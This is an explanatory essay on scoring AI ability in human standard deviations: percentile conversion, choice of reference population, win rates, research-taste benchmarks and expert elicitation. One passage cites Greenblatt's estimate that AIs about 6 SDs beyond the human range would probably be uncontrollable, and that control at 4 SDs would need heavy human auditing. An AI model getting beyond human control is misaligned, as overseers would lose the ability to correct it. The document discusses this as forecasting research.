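# Representing uncertain estimates of AI ability as distributions on a human scale

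## What it means to measure an AI in human standard deviations

People who forecast AI progress often describe an AI's ability by where it would rank among humans. A typical claim is that a model is "2 standard deviations above the median programmer", which means it would do better at some task than about 977 in every 1,000 programmers. The median programmer is the one in the middle of the ranking, and the standard deviation (SD) is the unit of distance from that middle. The same wording can describe much rarer ability, such as 6 SDs above the median, a level that about one person in a billion would reach.

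Estimates of an AI's ability in human standard deviations are rough, because nobody can test a model against a whole profession and many of the AIs that forecasters care about do not exist yet. It therefore makes sense to express each estimate as a probability distribution, which assigns probabilities to ranges of possible values, rather than as a single number.

### From a percentile to a score

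The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. It is easiest to interpret on a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, where about 68% of cases lie within 1 SD of the average, about 95% within 2 and about 99.7% within 3. A case's percentile is the percentage of cases below it. On a bell curve, each distance above or below the average in SDs corresponds to a fixed percentile: 1 SD above is the 84th, 2 SDs above is the 97.7th, and 1 SD below is the 16th.

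Many performance measures don't follow a bell curve, though. Some are closer to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so each step along the curve multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it. For these measures, the number of SDs between a person and the average depends on whether one takes logarithms first. Suppose the median person solves 10 puzzles an hour and each SD on the logarithmic scale doubles the count. Someone 2 SDs above average on that scale solves 40 puzzles an hour and beats 97.7% of people. But a few very fast solvers raise the average of the raw counts to 12.7 and their SD to 10, so the same person is 2.7 SDs above average on the raw scale.

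A footnote to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by going through the percentile. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group, and its model predicts when AIs will take over AI research and how fast they will improve afterwards. The definition has three steps:

1. Take the group of people against whom the AI is to be placed (the reference population), and imagine drawing new members without limit from the process that produced it.
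2. Find the AI's percentile *p* among these imagined people, written as a fraction between 0 and 1.
3. Set the AI's score *s* equal to the inverse of the normal distribution function at *p*, or *s* = Φ⁻¹(*p*).

The function Φ takes a distance from the mean in SDs and returns the share of a bell curve that lies below that point. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a share and returns the distance. The AI's human-relative score is Φ⁻¹(*p*), which any spreadsheet can calculate. A *p* of 0.5 gives a score of 0, 0.9 gives 1.28, 0.99 gives 2.33 and 0.999 gives 3.09.

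This calculation uses only people's rank order, so the population's scores form a bell curve by construction, whatever the raw results looked like. The score therefore doesn't measure how much better one person is than the next. Going from 2 to 3 might triple a person's useful output in one trade and make no visible difference in another. Converting scores to output requires a further assumption, often that output is lognormally distributed.

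### A profession of two million people

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, illustrates the scale using the example of a profession with 2 million members.

| Score *s* | Share of people ahead | Rank among 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 6 | about 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | about 50,000 |
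| 3 | 1 in 740 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | about 63 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | just above the best person |

Each additional SD reduces the number of people ahead of the AI by a larger factor. Moving from 0 to 1 SD cuts that number by a factor of three, moving from 3 to 4 by more than forty, and moving from 4 to 5 by more than a hundred. A forecast that an AI will gain one more SD therefore implies a much larger proportional improvement in rank when the AI is already near the top.

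Other human-based scales space abilities differently. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) grades test questions by how rare success would be in the world's population. One person in *B*^*L* can answer a question of level *L*, where *B* is a base estimated separately for each kind of ability. With a base of 10, going from one person in a thousand to one in a million is three levels, and so is going from one in a million to one in a billion. In SDs, the first step is about 1.7 and the second only about 1.2. Either scale works for labelling positions, but the choice matters when someone assumes that AIs improve at a steady rate, because progress that is steady on one scale speeds up or slows down on the other.

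### Past the best living person

Counting how many people an AI beats stops working as a measure in the bottom row of the table. An AI that beats all 2 million members of the profession has a *p* of 1 among them, and Φ⁻¹ has no finite value at 1. Every AI better than the best person would get the same infinite score, however far ahead it was.

This happens sooner with small populations. Suppose an AI outperforms all 200 researchers at a company, but one in 300 researchers hired in the same way from the same schools would have matched it. Its score is then about 2.7, which is good but well within the scale. The definition starts from imagined sampling because the 200 researchers are one draw from a hiring process that could have selected others. The AI Futures Project suggests picturing parallel Earths, each with its own staff of researchers.

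Real test samples are also unlikely to contain the full range of human ability. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving an AI and a large sample of adults the same tasks, then placing the AI by the percentage of the sample it outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning. They concede that even a very representative sample would probably miss part of the human range, so they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from an AI that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten.

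We can extend the table to higher scores by imagining parallel Earths. In Greenblatt's profession, a score of 5 would belong to the best person across two Earths, 6 to the best across 500, and 7 to the best across 400,000. Forecasters need scores this high. For example, the AI Futures Model includes a milestone called the "superintelligent AI researcher", an AI whose lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. Since the median researcher scores 0, the AI must score three times as high as the best researcher. If the best researcher scores 3, the AI must score 9, a level that about one in nine billion billion draws from the distribution would reach.

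Taken literally, that makes no sense, as Greenblatt acknowledges. Human brains are physical objects, and he guesses that human variation ends somewhere around 7 to 9 SDs above the median, beyond which no number of Earths would produce such a person. He gives the example of the board game Go, where he thinks the best program developers could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. The three-step definition, applied strictly, then fails again because *p* is 1 and the score is infinite.

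Greenblatt's solution is to suppose that some underlying driver of ability follows a bell curve among humans, and that more capable AIs continue along the same curve past the human range. This is workable, but it changes what the number means. Someone could check a score of 3 by testing enough people, but a score of 9 is defined only by extending the curve, so two forecasters can agree on it and still have quite different AIs in mind.

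### Two distributions on one axis

So far "distribution" has meant the population distribution, which is the spread of ability among people and doesn't depend on any AI. In a firm of 1,000 programmers whose scores follow the bell curve, about 680 score within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 23 score more than two standard deviations above it.

An estimator's belief about one AI's score is a different kind of distribution, called an uncertainty distribution. After watching a model work through a few dozen tasks, the estimator might put its score at 2, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 1 and 3. The range from the distribution's 10th to its 90th percentile, here 1 to 3, is its 80% interval. The model has one score for a given task under given conditions, and the distribution is spread out only because the estimator does not know that score exactly.

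The distribution of ability in the population and the estimator's belief about the AI are easy to confuse because both are often bell curves and both have an SD. The population's SD is the unit on the axis, so it equals 1 by definition. The belief's SD, about 0.8 of those units in this example, measures uncertainty about the AI's ability. More testing could shrink it to 0.3 without changing how ability varies among programmers.

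An AI that is 2 SDs above the median programmer is better than 97.7% of programmers. People often misread that percentage as the probability that the AI beats the median programmer, which depends on how uncertain the estimate is. If the estimate is centered on 2 with an SD of 0.8, the probability is about 99%. With an SD of 2, it is only 84%.

Keeping the distributions separate also changes practical answers, such as how many of the firm's 1,000 programmers the estimator should expect to be better than the model. The point estimate of 2 gives 23, while averaging over the estimator's whole belief about the score gives about 59. The average is higher because a true score of 1 would put about 159 programmers ahead of the model, 136 more than the point estimate gives, while a true score of 3 would put about one ahead, which is only 22 fewer.

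### Effective compute, and what the scores are for

Forecasters mostly want to know about AIs that nobody has built, so they tie scores to a quantity they can project, usually effective compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If new methods need a tenth of the operations that old ones needed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations with the new methods is equivalent to one of 10²⁶ with the old.

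The growth rate of the efficiency gain is poorly known. The Epoch AI essay's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This distribution represents uncertainty about a single rate, not variation across a population. The interval is lopsided in ordinary numbers but symmetric in ratios, with each end a factor of five from the best guess, so a lognormal curve fits it well.

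Effective compute is less solid than its units suggest. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that "the same performance" means nothing until someone picks a measure of performance. They also doubt that a single figure for training compute still determines what a model can do.

Those three forecasters, all of the AI Futures Project, are among the main users of human-relative scores. Their model applies the scores to research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. More effective compute improves an AI's research taste, better taste speeds up research, and faster research increases effective compute. The strength of this loop largely determines how long the model predicts it will take to get from AIs that match the best human researchers to AIs far beyond them. In August 2026, Lifland raised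 two of his estimates for this part of the model because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Its early results put the AI model Opus 5 level with expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers, so the part of the scale just above expert level already matters in practice.

Greenblatt asks a related question: what would AIs be like one year after they fully automate AI research, and could people still control them? He multiplies the growth in effective compute he expects by a rate of gain in SDs, and arrives at AIs about 6 SDs above the human range, running fast and in very large numbers. He thinks those would probably be uncontrollable. At 4 SDs above the range, with firm limits on speed and numbers, control might just be possible with a great deal of human auditing. The 2 SD difference between these cases is small compared with the error he allows for in his figures.

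Some forecasts don't use such scores. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, presents a model by Thomas Kwa with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa's model leaves out research taste as a separate skill, but it still predicts when AI research will be almost fully automated, with a median of late 2032. Kwa uses it only to predict when automation will arrive. For the speed of progress afterwards, Kwa refers readers to the AI Futures Model and how it handles superhuman research taste.

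## Choosing the people, the task and the conditions of comparison

A human-relative score is meaningful only for a specified reference population, task, and set of conditions under which the AI and the people perform the task. Changing any of these can move the score by a full SD even if the AI stays the same.

### One exam result, four groups of people

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The 90th percentile corresponds to a human-relative score of 1.28. Martínez re-evaluated the claim in 2024 by keeping the model's reported mark, 298 out of 400, and comparing it with different groups of test takers. OpenAI's percentile is consistent with charts from February sittings in Illinois. As he explains in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's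 Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, most people who sit in February have already failed in July, and repeat takers tend to do worse.

The table gives his percentiles for four groups, with the equivalent in SDs in brackets.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th (+1.28) | 95th (+1.64) | 69th (+0.50) |
| July test takers | 68th (+0.47) | 86th (+1.08) | 48th (−0.05) |
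| First-time takers | 62nd (+0.31) | 79th (+0.81) | 42nd (−0.20) |
| First-time takers who passed | 48th (−0.05) | 69th (+0.50) | 15th (−1.04) |

The lower two rows are less certain than the others. Nobody publishes percentiles for first-time takers, so Martínez took their published average, estimated the standard deviation from other exam statistics and assumed a normal distribution.

The whole-exam score falls by 1.3 SDs from the top row to the bottom. Which row is right depends on the question. Martínez recommends using first-time takers for a general comparison, and those who pass for a comparison with actual lawyers. The top row is a reasonable choice for estimating how GPT-4 would have placed among people taking the February exam.

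The columns show the effect of the task. In every row GPT-4 does at least 1 SD better on multiple choice than on essays, and essays are closer to what lawyers do all day. (The essay marks are also less certain, because the original graders don't report using the official marking guidelines.)

Martínez also tested the effect of changing only the prompt. He gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions with a bare request for an answer, and again with a prompt that explained the setting and included worked examples. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 79.5%, which moved GPT-4 from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among people who passed, or from −0.05 to +0.92.

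### Time, tools and copies

The conditions of comparison include the prompts, how much time each side has, which tools it may use, how much it may spend and how many attempts count.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a fairly careful comparison of this kind. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The testers are skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context, as a new hire would. An AI that outperforms them could still rank well below people who already know the project.

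METR's results also show why the number of attempts matters. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would get roughly half of the tasks right with one attempt at each, but could approach two-thirds with many copies working in parallel and a reliable way to pick out a correct answer. The estimator has to decide and state whether that counts as the same AI doing better or as a team of AIs.

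Greenblatt estimates the quality of AI researchers separately from their speed and number. He guesses that when AIs fully automate AI research, a company will be able to run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the 10th-best human research scientist. Only the estimate of quality belongs on the SD scale, where 10th place in a field of 2 million people is a score of about 4.4. But a copy working at 50 times human speed does 50 days of thinking in one day. If the comparison gives each side one calendar day, the copy will score higher than 4.4 on any task where extra thinking helps. A comparison at equal cost would give yet another score.

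A usable estimate therefore needs a sentence like "One copy of the model, with the usual programming tools and one working day, scores 2 among professional software engineers at fixing bugs in unfamiliar code."

### Moving a score between populations

Often the people in the evidence are not the group the forecast is about. A test might compare an AI with programmers in general, while the forecaster wants to know how it would rank inside a leading AI company. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that people in a field are usually already above average at its work. A leading company then selects from among them.

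Greenblatt puts rough numbers on this second selection. In a field of 2 million software engineers or AI researchers, he guesses, the company's median employee is at about +1.5 SD and its best few researchers are at about +4.5. To move an AI's score from the field to the company:

1. Place the company's researchers on the field's scale.
2. Find the share of them who are below the AI.
3. Convert that share into a score with Φ⁻¹, as before.

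If the company's researchers form a bell curve on the field's scale, with mean *m* and standard deviation *d*, the three steps reduce to one formula:

*s*(company) = (*s*(field) − *m*) / *d*

Greenblatt's guess gives *m* = 1.5 but not *d*, which we can estimate from the company's size. The best of 1,000 researchers should be about 3.1 company SDs above the company median. That distance is 3 field SDs (from 1.5 to 4.5), so *d* is close to 1. An AI at +3 in the field then scores 1.5 in the company, where about 67 of the 1,000 researchers are ahead of it. If the company has 100 researchers, the same reasoning gives a *d* of about 1.3 and a company score of 1.2.

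The weakest assumption here is that ability within the company follows a bell curve. If the company instead hired its 1,000 researchers at random from the top 13% of the field, its median would still be +1.5, but only about 10 researchers would be ahead of an AI at +3, and the AI's company score would be 2.3. The best researcher would also be nearer +3.6 than +4.5, so Greenblatt's figures imply a company that is unusually good at attracting top researchers. The conversion also assumes that both scales rank people on the same task. A company that hires for mathematical skill may have a median well below +1.5 at writing clear documentation.

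Claims about multiples are especially sensitive to the choice of population, because changing it moves the zero. With the company's best researcher at 3, the AI Futures Model's "superintelligent AI researcher" is at 9, which is 10.5 on the field's scale when *d* is 1. Someone who took "the median researcher" to mean the median of the whole field would instead triple the best researcher's +4.5 and get 13.5, which is 3 SDs higher.

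Greenblatt admits that he mixes populations to some extent. He estimates how fast AIs gain SDs within a profession partly from exams such as the SAT, whose SDs describe a much broader group. He doesn't think this matters much compared with his other sources of error, but it could matter somewhat. If the spread of the relevant ability within a profession were 0.8 times the spread in the broader group, each SD on the exam would equal 1.25 SDs in the profession, and the 7.2 SDs he expects AIs to gain in the first year after full automation would become 9. That increase of 1.8 SDs is nearly as large as the 2 SD gap between his controllable and uncontrollable cases.

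### Is one SD always the same amount of ability?

The main objection to the whole approach is that test scores are ordinal, meaning they show who did better but not by how much. SDs computed from ranks have the same limit, even if they look evenly spaced.

Running is a helpful contrast because speed has a unit. Suppose runners average 5 metres per second with an SD of 1 metre per second. Each SD is then the same difference in speed anywhere on the scale, so someone 9 SDs above average runs at 14 metres per second.

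Now suppose the stopwatch is broken and we know only the order in which the runners finished. We can still give every runner a score from their rank, but the ranks are equally consistent with each SD adding 1 metre per second and with each SD adding 20%. Under either assumption, a runner with a score of 1 runs at 6 metres per second. At a score of 2 the speeds differ only slightly, at 7 and 7.2 metres per second, but at 9 they are 14 and 26.

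Programming and research ability have no direct measure like a stopwatch time. Critics of capability measurement conclude that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. They argue that a test score has to be linked to the skill the test measures, and that skill to what people care about. Both links usually preserve order, so if you get 6 out of 10 on a maths test and I get 4, you are probably better at maths. But they preserve equal distances only if both are close to exact laws, which they almost never are. Even a perfect measurement of a skill doesn't help if the skill is only loosely related to what people care about. A footballer who runs 10% faster is not thereby 10% better at football. IQ has the same problem, since the gap from 85 to 100 equals the gap from 130 to 145 because the people who built the scale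 defined it that way.

I think the critics are right about this, but it does less damage than it might seem to.

A scale can be useful even if it is a convention, as long as everyone applies it in the same way. For example, a "speed quotient" could give the average runner 100 points and add 15 for each standard deviation above the average. A car doing 50 metres per second would get 775, which has a clear meaning even though no human could reach it.

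The car example relies on a speedometer. Past the best human, a scale built from ranks has no equivalent except the extended bell curve. Forecasters can still check whether AIs gain SDs at a steady rate as developers train them with more effective compute. If they do, the pattern helps with prediction, regardless of how much ability an SD represents. But the scale alone can't support a claim that going from 2 to 3 SDs is as big an improvement as going from 5 to 6, or that ability itself is speeding up.

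### Uneven skills

Giving a single score also assumes the task is narrow enough for one number to describe performance on it. Compared with people who had passed the bar exam, GPT-4 was close to the median overall, but half an SD above it on multiple choice and a full SD below it on essays. Greenblatt expects much larger gaps in future, so that AIs may be radically superhuman at some parts of a profession by the time they compete with top experts across all of it.

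Current models performed unevenly in tests from November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's latest results on skills that matter for AI research, which they say are getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's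 standard for an employee.

An average of subskill scores has to be rescaled before it can be used as a combined score. An AI that scores 4 at writing code and 0 at choosing experiments has an average of 2. Few people are equally far from the median at both skills, so people's averages vary less than their scores on either one. If the two skills have a correlation of 0.5 among researchers, the SD of the averages is 0.87, and the AI's combined score is 2 / 0.87, or 2.3. A typical human with that combined score would score about 2 on both skills. The AI would be far more useful than that person for writing code and far less useful for choosing experiments, so for most purposes it is better to keep the two scores separate.

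### Two other scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares AIs with one another and leaves people out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test.

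Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum, so it can still separate models that have all beaten every human, as long as someone keeps writing harder benchmarks. But no one can tell from an ECI of 160 how many programmers the model would outperform. The index also combines uneven skills into one number, which fits some results poorly. Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The index's top two models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were among the six that fell short in Hong's test.

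METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long the AI can work alone. Hours are easier to picture than standard deviations and have a true zero, but they don't show how the AI ranks among people. Most engineers can finish a week-long task if they have the week, so we can't infer from a one-week horizon what share of them the AI would beat.

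The choice of people also matters for this scale. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Time horizons and the capability scores behind the ECI rank models in a fairly similar order, but progress looks very different on the two scales. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability scores rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. Their conversion formula translates that gain into a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold every year.

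## Turning test results and expert judgement into a first estimate

After choosing the people, the task and the conditions, an estimator needs a starting value for the score and a first idea of how wrong it might be. The best evidence is a test that the AI and a sample of people have both taken. Head-to-head comparisons are nearly as good. If neither exists, the estimator has to ask experts who know the work and the model, and then widen their ranges, which are usually too narrow.

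### A percentile and its sampling error

Suppose 50 people from the reference population take a test and the AI beats 45 of them. That puts the AI at the 90th percentile, which corresponds to a score of 1.28. Another 50 people would probably have given a slightly different percentile. The typical size of this sampling error, called the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a share *p* measured on *n* people. Here it is 0.042, or about 4 percentage points.

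Dividing by the height of the bell curve at the AI's score turns this into SDs:

standard error of *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / φ(*s*)

The normal density φ(*s*) measures how concentrated people are at point *s* on the scale. At 1.28 it is about 0.175, so a strip one-tenth of an SD wide holds about 1.75% of people. Dividing the standard error of 4.2 percentage points (0.042) by this density converts it to 0.24 SD. The 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from 0.97 to 1.59.

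Fewer people are near the top of the scale, so the same test is less precise for a stronger AI. With 50 testers, the standard error is 0.18 for an AI that beats 25 of them and 0.41 for one that beats 49. The formula is only a rough guide in the second case, because losing to one more tester would lower the score from 2.05 to 1.75. An AI that beats all 50 has no finite score and requires a different method. Halving the standard error takes four times as many testers, so for an AI at the 90th percentile, going from 50 testers to 200 reduces it from 0.24 to 0.12.

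This holds only if the people tested are a random sample of the reference population and the AI's score is stable. If the score changes from run to run, whoever makes the estimate should average the AI's scores over several runs.

### Win rates

In many evaluations, a judge compares the AI's work with a person's work on the same task and picks the better one, so the result is a win rate rather than a mark. If the better performer always wins, the AI's win rate against randomly chosen people is its percentile, and a win rate of 84% gives a score of 1.

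But people have good and bad days, and so do AIs. Let a person's result on one task equal their ability plus some luck, where the luck has an SD of *t* on the human scale, and let the AI's result vary in the same way. The gap between the AI's result and a random person's then averages *s*. Its variance (the square of its SD) is 1 from differences in ability among people, plus *t*² from the person's luck and another *t*² from the AI's. The AI wins whenever the gap is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(*s*/√(1 + 2*t*²)). Solving for *s* gives

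*s* = Φ⁻¹(win rate) × √(1 + 2*t*²)

With *t* = 1, a win rate of 84% means a score of about 1.7. Luck pulls every win rate towards 50%, so the AI needs a bigger lead in ability to reach the same win rate.

We can find *t* by having the same people do two comparable tasks. If their results on the two correlate at *r*, then *t*² = (1 − *r*)/*r*. A correlation of 0.8 gives a *t* of 0.5, and the 84% win rate then means a score of 1.2. A correlation of 0.2 gives a *t* of 2 and a score of 3. When nobody has retested the people, the uncertainty in the score from not knowing *t* is much larger than the sampling error, which is 0.26 for 100 comparisons against 100 different people at *t* = 1.

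Unreliable judges have the same effect as luck. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a small trial in which AI safety researchers chose between research proposals by people and proposals by an AI system. The AI's proposals won about half the time, but the judges also agreed with one another only about half the time, as often as they would by chance. Judges that unreliable would produce a win rate near 50% whoever wrote the better proposals, so the formula would rate the AI as equal to the median human author even if it were much better or worse.

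### Accuracy against expert preferences

The main part of Baig and colleagues' work is a benchmark of research taste, also called TASTE, which tests whether models can tell good AI safety proposals from weaker ones. They built it as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers to each question.
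3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. It also limited how often any one proposal could appear.

This left 92 pairs. In each, the confident researcher's preference counts as the right answer, and the model has to predict it.

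To estimate how well people would do, the team compared these answers with the scores of researchers from outside that discussion. The two agreed on 77% of the 85 pairs where the outside researchers' scores weren't tied, and on 83% of the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals.

The 19 models, all released by July 2026, did much worse. Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's score has a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, so the order of the models means little. Opus 5, which matched experts in P-Zero Research's early results on taste tasks with checkable answers, scored 51% here.

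Fable 5 scored 60% and the average researcher 77%, but turning these results into a human-relative score requires knowing what share of researchers would score below 60%. If researchers' accuracy has an SD of 5 points, Fable 5 is 3.4 SDs below the average researcher, and practically everyone in the field beats it. If the SD is 10 points, its score is −1.7. If the SD is 17 points, its score is −1, and it is ahead of about one researcher in six.

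We can't tell from the data which of these is right. Baig and colleagues report that researchers' confident preferences matched other people's between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the researcher. But each rate is based on 2 to 30 comparisons, and the rates of seven equally good judges would vary about as much by chance.

The test also has a ceiling, because each answer counted as correct is one researcher's opinion, and a single person supplied 38 of the 92. Suppose each researcher independently picks the truly better proposal with probability *q*. Two researchers then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², or 77% when *q* is 0.87. A flawless judge would match the answers 87% of the time, only 10 points above the average researcher. A test of this kind can therefore show that a model is worse than experts, but it can reveal little about how far a model surpasses them.

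Some critics object that neither side had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and 17% of their disagreements happened because one of them had misread the text. The models couldn't search the web, and the leading ones wrote at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer. Only the researchers could discuss the proposals, which seems to have mattered because their preferences before the discussion matched outsiders' just 53% of the time.

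The objection is a good one, but it limits the scope of the result more than it undermines it. TASTE compares models working alone with researchers who have each talked to a colleague, and both are making quick judgements. We don't know how they would compare after a day's work on each proposal. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort went from low to maximum, so extra time might help it further, although most other models gained little or nothing.

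An informal trial by the same team comes closer to giving a score, because it ranked AI work directly among human work. In December 2025 the team entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for a research fellowship. The other proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and the selectors didn't know that any were AI-written. One AI proposal ranked 37th out of 74, a score of almost exactly 0. The other came last, which puts it at about −2.2 or below. Two proposals are a tiny sample, and the team had picked them as the best of 40, so a typical AI proposal would probably have done worse.

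### Picking the next step in a research project

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) includes a head-to-head test of a similar skill. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' working sessions with Claude, its AI model, where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models proposed a next step based on the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better.

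Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Assuming no luck on either side, the win-rate formula converts 64% to a score of 0.36, slightly above the median Anthropic researcher.

Anthropic's test doesn't show how often the models would beat researchers overall, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly, and it says the comparison isn't like-for-like. When it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time, for a score of −0.84. The overall win rate depends on how often researchers choose badly. If they do so at one moment in ten and choose well at the rest, the win rate is about 24% and the score is −0.7. If they choose badly half the time, the figures are 42% and −0.2. Real sessions also contain many middling choices, which neither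 set covers, and a Claude judge may favour Claude's suggestions.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone. Both models faced the same moments and the same kind of judge, so the selection matters less when comparing them. Anthropic uses the test this way, to track models over time.

Some tests have no human results, so a model's performance on them can't be converted to a score on a human scale. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) asked models to predict which of 38 machine learning papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but experts might too. The team didn't try the task on people and calls this a weakness.

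### Asking people when there is no usable test

Sometimes a company's tests are too easy for its model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were mostly saturated for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, meaning the model scored near the maximum, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

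People tend to answer less carefully when a question is asked casually. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what it would be with no AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have thought hard about what the question meant.

Structured elicitation is a more careful way to ask experts for estimates. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend it only where data are missing or uninformative. They advise asking each expert for the values at a few percentiles, typically three, of their belief about an uncertain quantity. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) outlines one common procedure. The experts clarify what the question means and write down their estimates privately. They then compare answers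 and discuss the differences with a facilitator before giving final estimates, which the organisers combine.

Few people think naturally in SDs, so for a human-relative score it is easier to ask about ranks:

1. State the people, the task and the conditions, then ask: "Out of 100 professional software engineers, how many would do worse than the model?"
2. Ask for a low number, such that there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the truth is lower.
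3. Ask for a high number, such that there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the truth is higher.
4. Ask for the middle number, with the truth equally likely to be above or below it.
5. Convert each answer into a score with Φ⁻¹.

Suppose a judge gives 60, 90 and 98 out of 100 engineers as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each answer as a fraction gives 0.25, 1.28 and 2.05, which are the same percentiles of the judge's belief about the score because Φ⁻¹ keeps numbers in the same order. It doesn't preserve averages, so an estimator who wants the average score should first fit a curve to the three converted values. For an AI near the top of the field, the question should be about 10,000 engineers instead of 100.

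Experts give the ends of their range before their best guess because of anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they think of. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, demonstrated anchoring with about 180 people on his training courses. He asked them how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely that it had counted more than 2 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both. Similarly, someone who starts with a best guess may not move far enough from it when setting the ends of the range.

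For ranges, though, the evidence that order matters is weak. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Mandel, Collins and colleagues ran three experiments in which some people gave their best guess first and others gave it last. The order made no difference to how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Asking for the extremes first does no harm, but we can't rely on it to make ranges wide enough. Asking about the two ends in separate questions has more support, since Mandel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people gave wider ranges that way.

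The estimate uses the 10th and 90th percentiles rather than the 1st and 99th because people are poor at telling small probabilities apart. O'Hagan asked another group to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow Airport. Some first gave a journey time that they were 95% confident of beating, and others a time that they were "almost sure" of beating. Both sets of answers averaged about 90 minutes.

Hanea and colleagues report that current advice is to use 4 to 10 judges. A smaller group is too sensitive to one odd opinion, and beyond about 12, each extra person adds very little. They suggest choosing people with varied backgrounds, because research has found that neither credentials nor colleagues' recommendations predict who will judge uncertain facts well.

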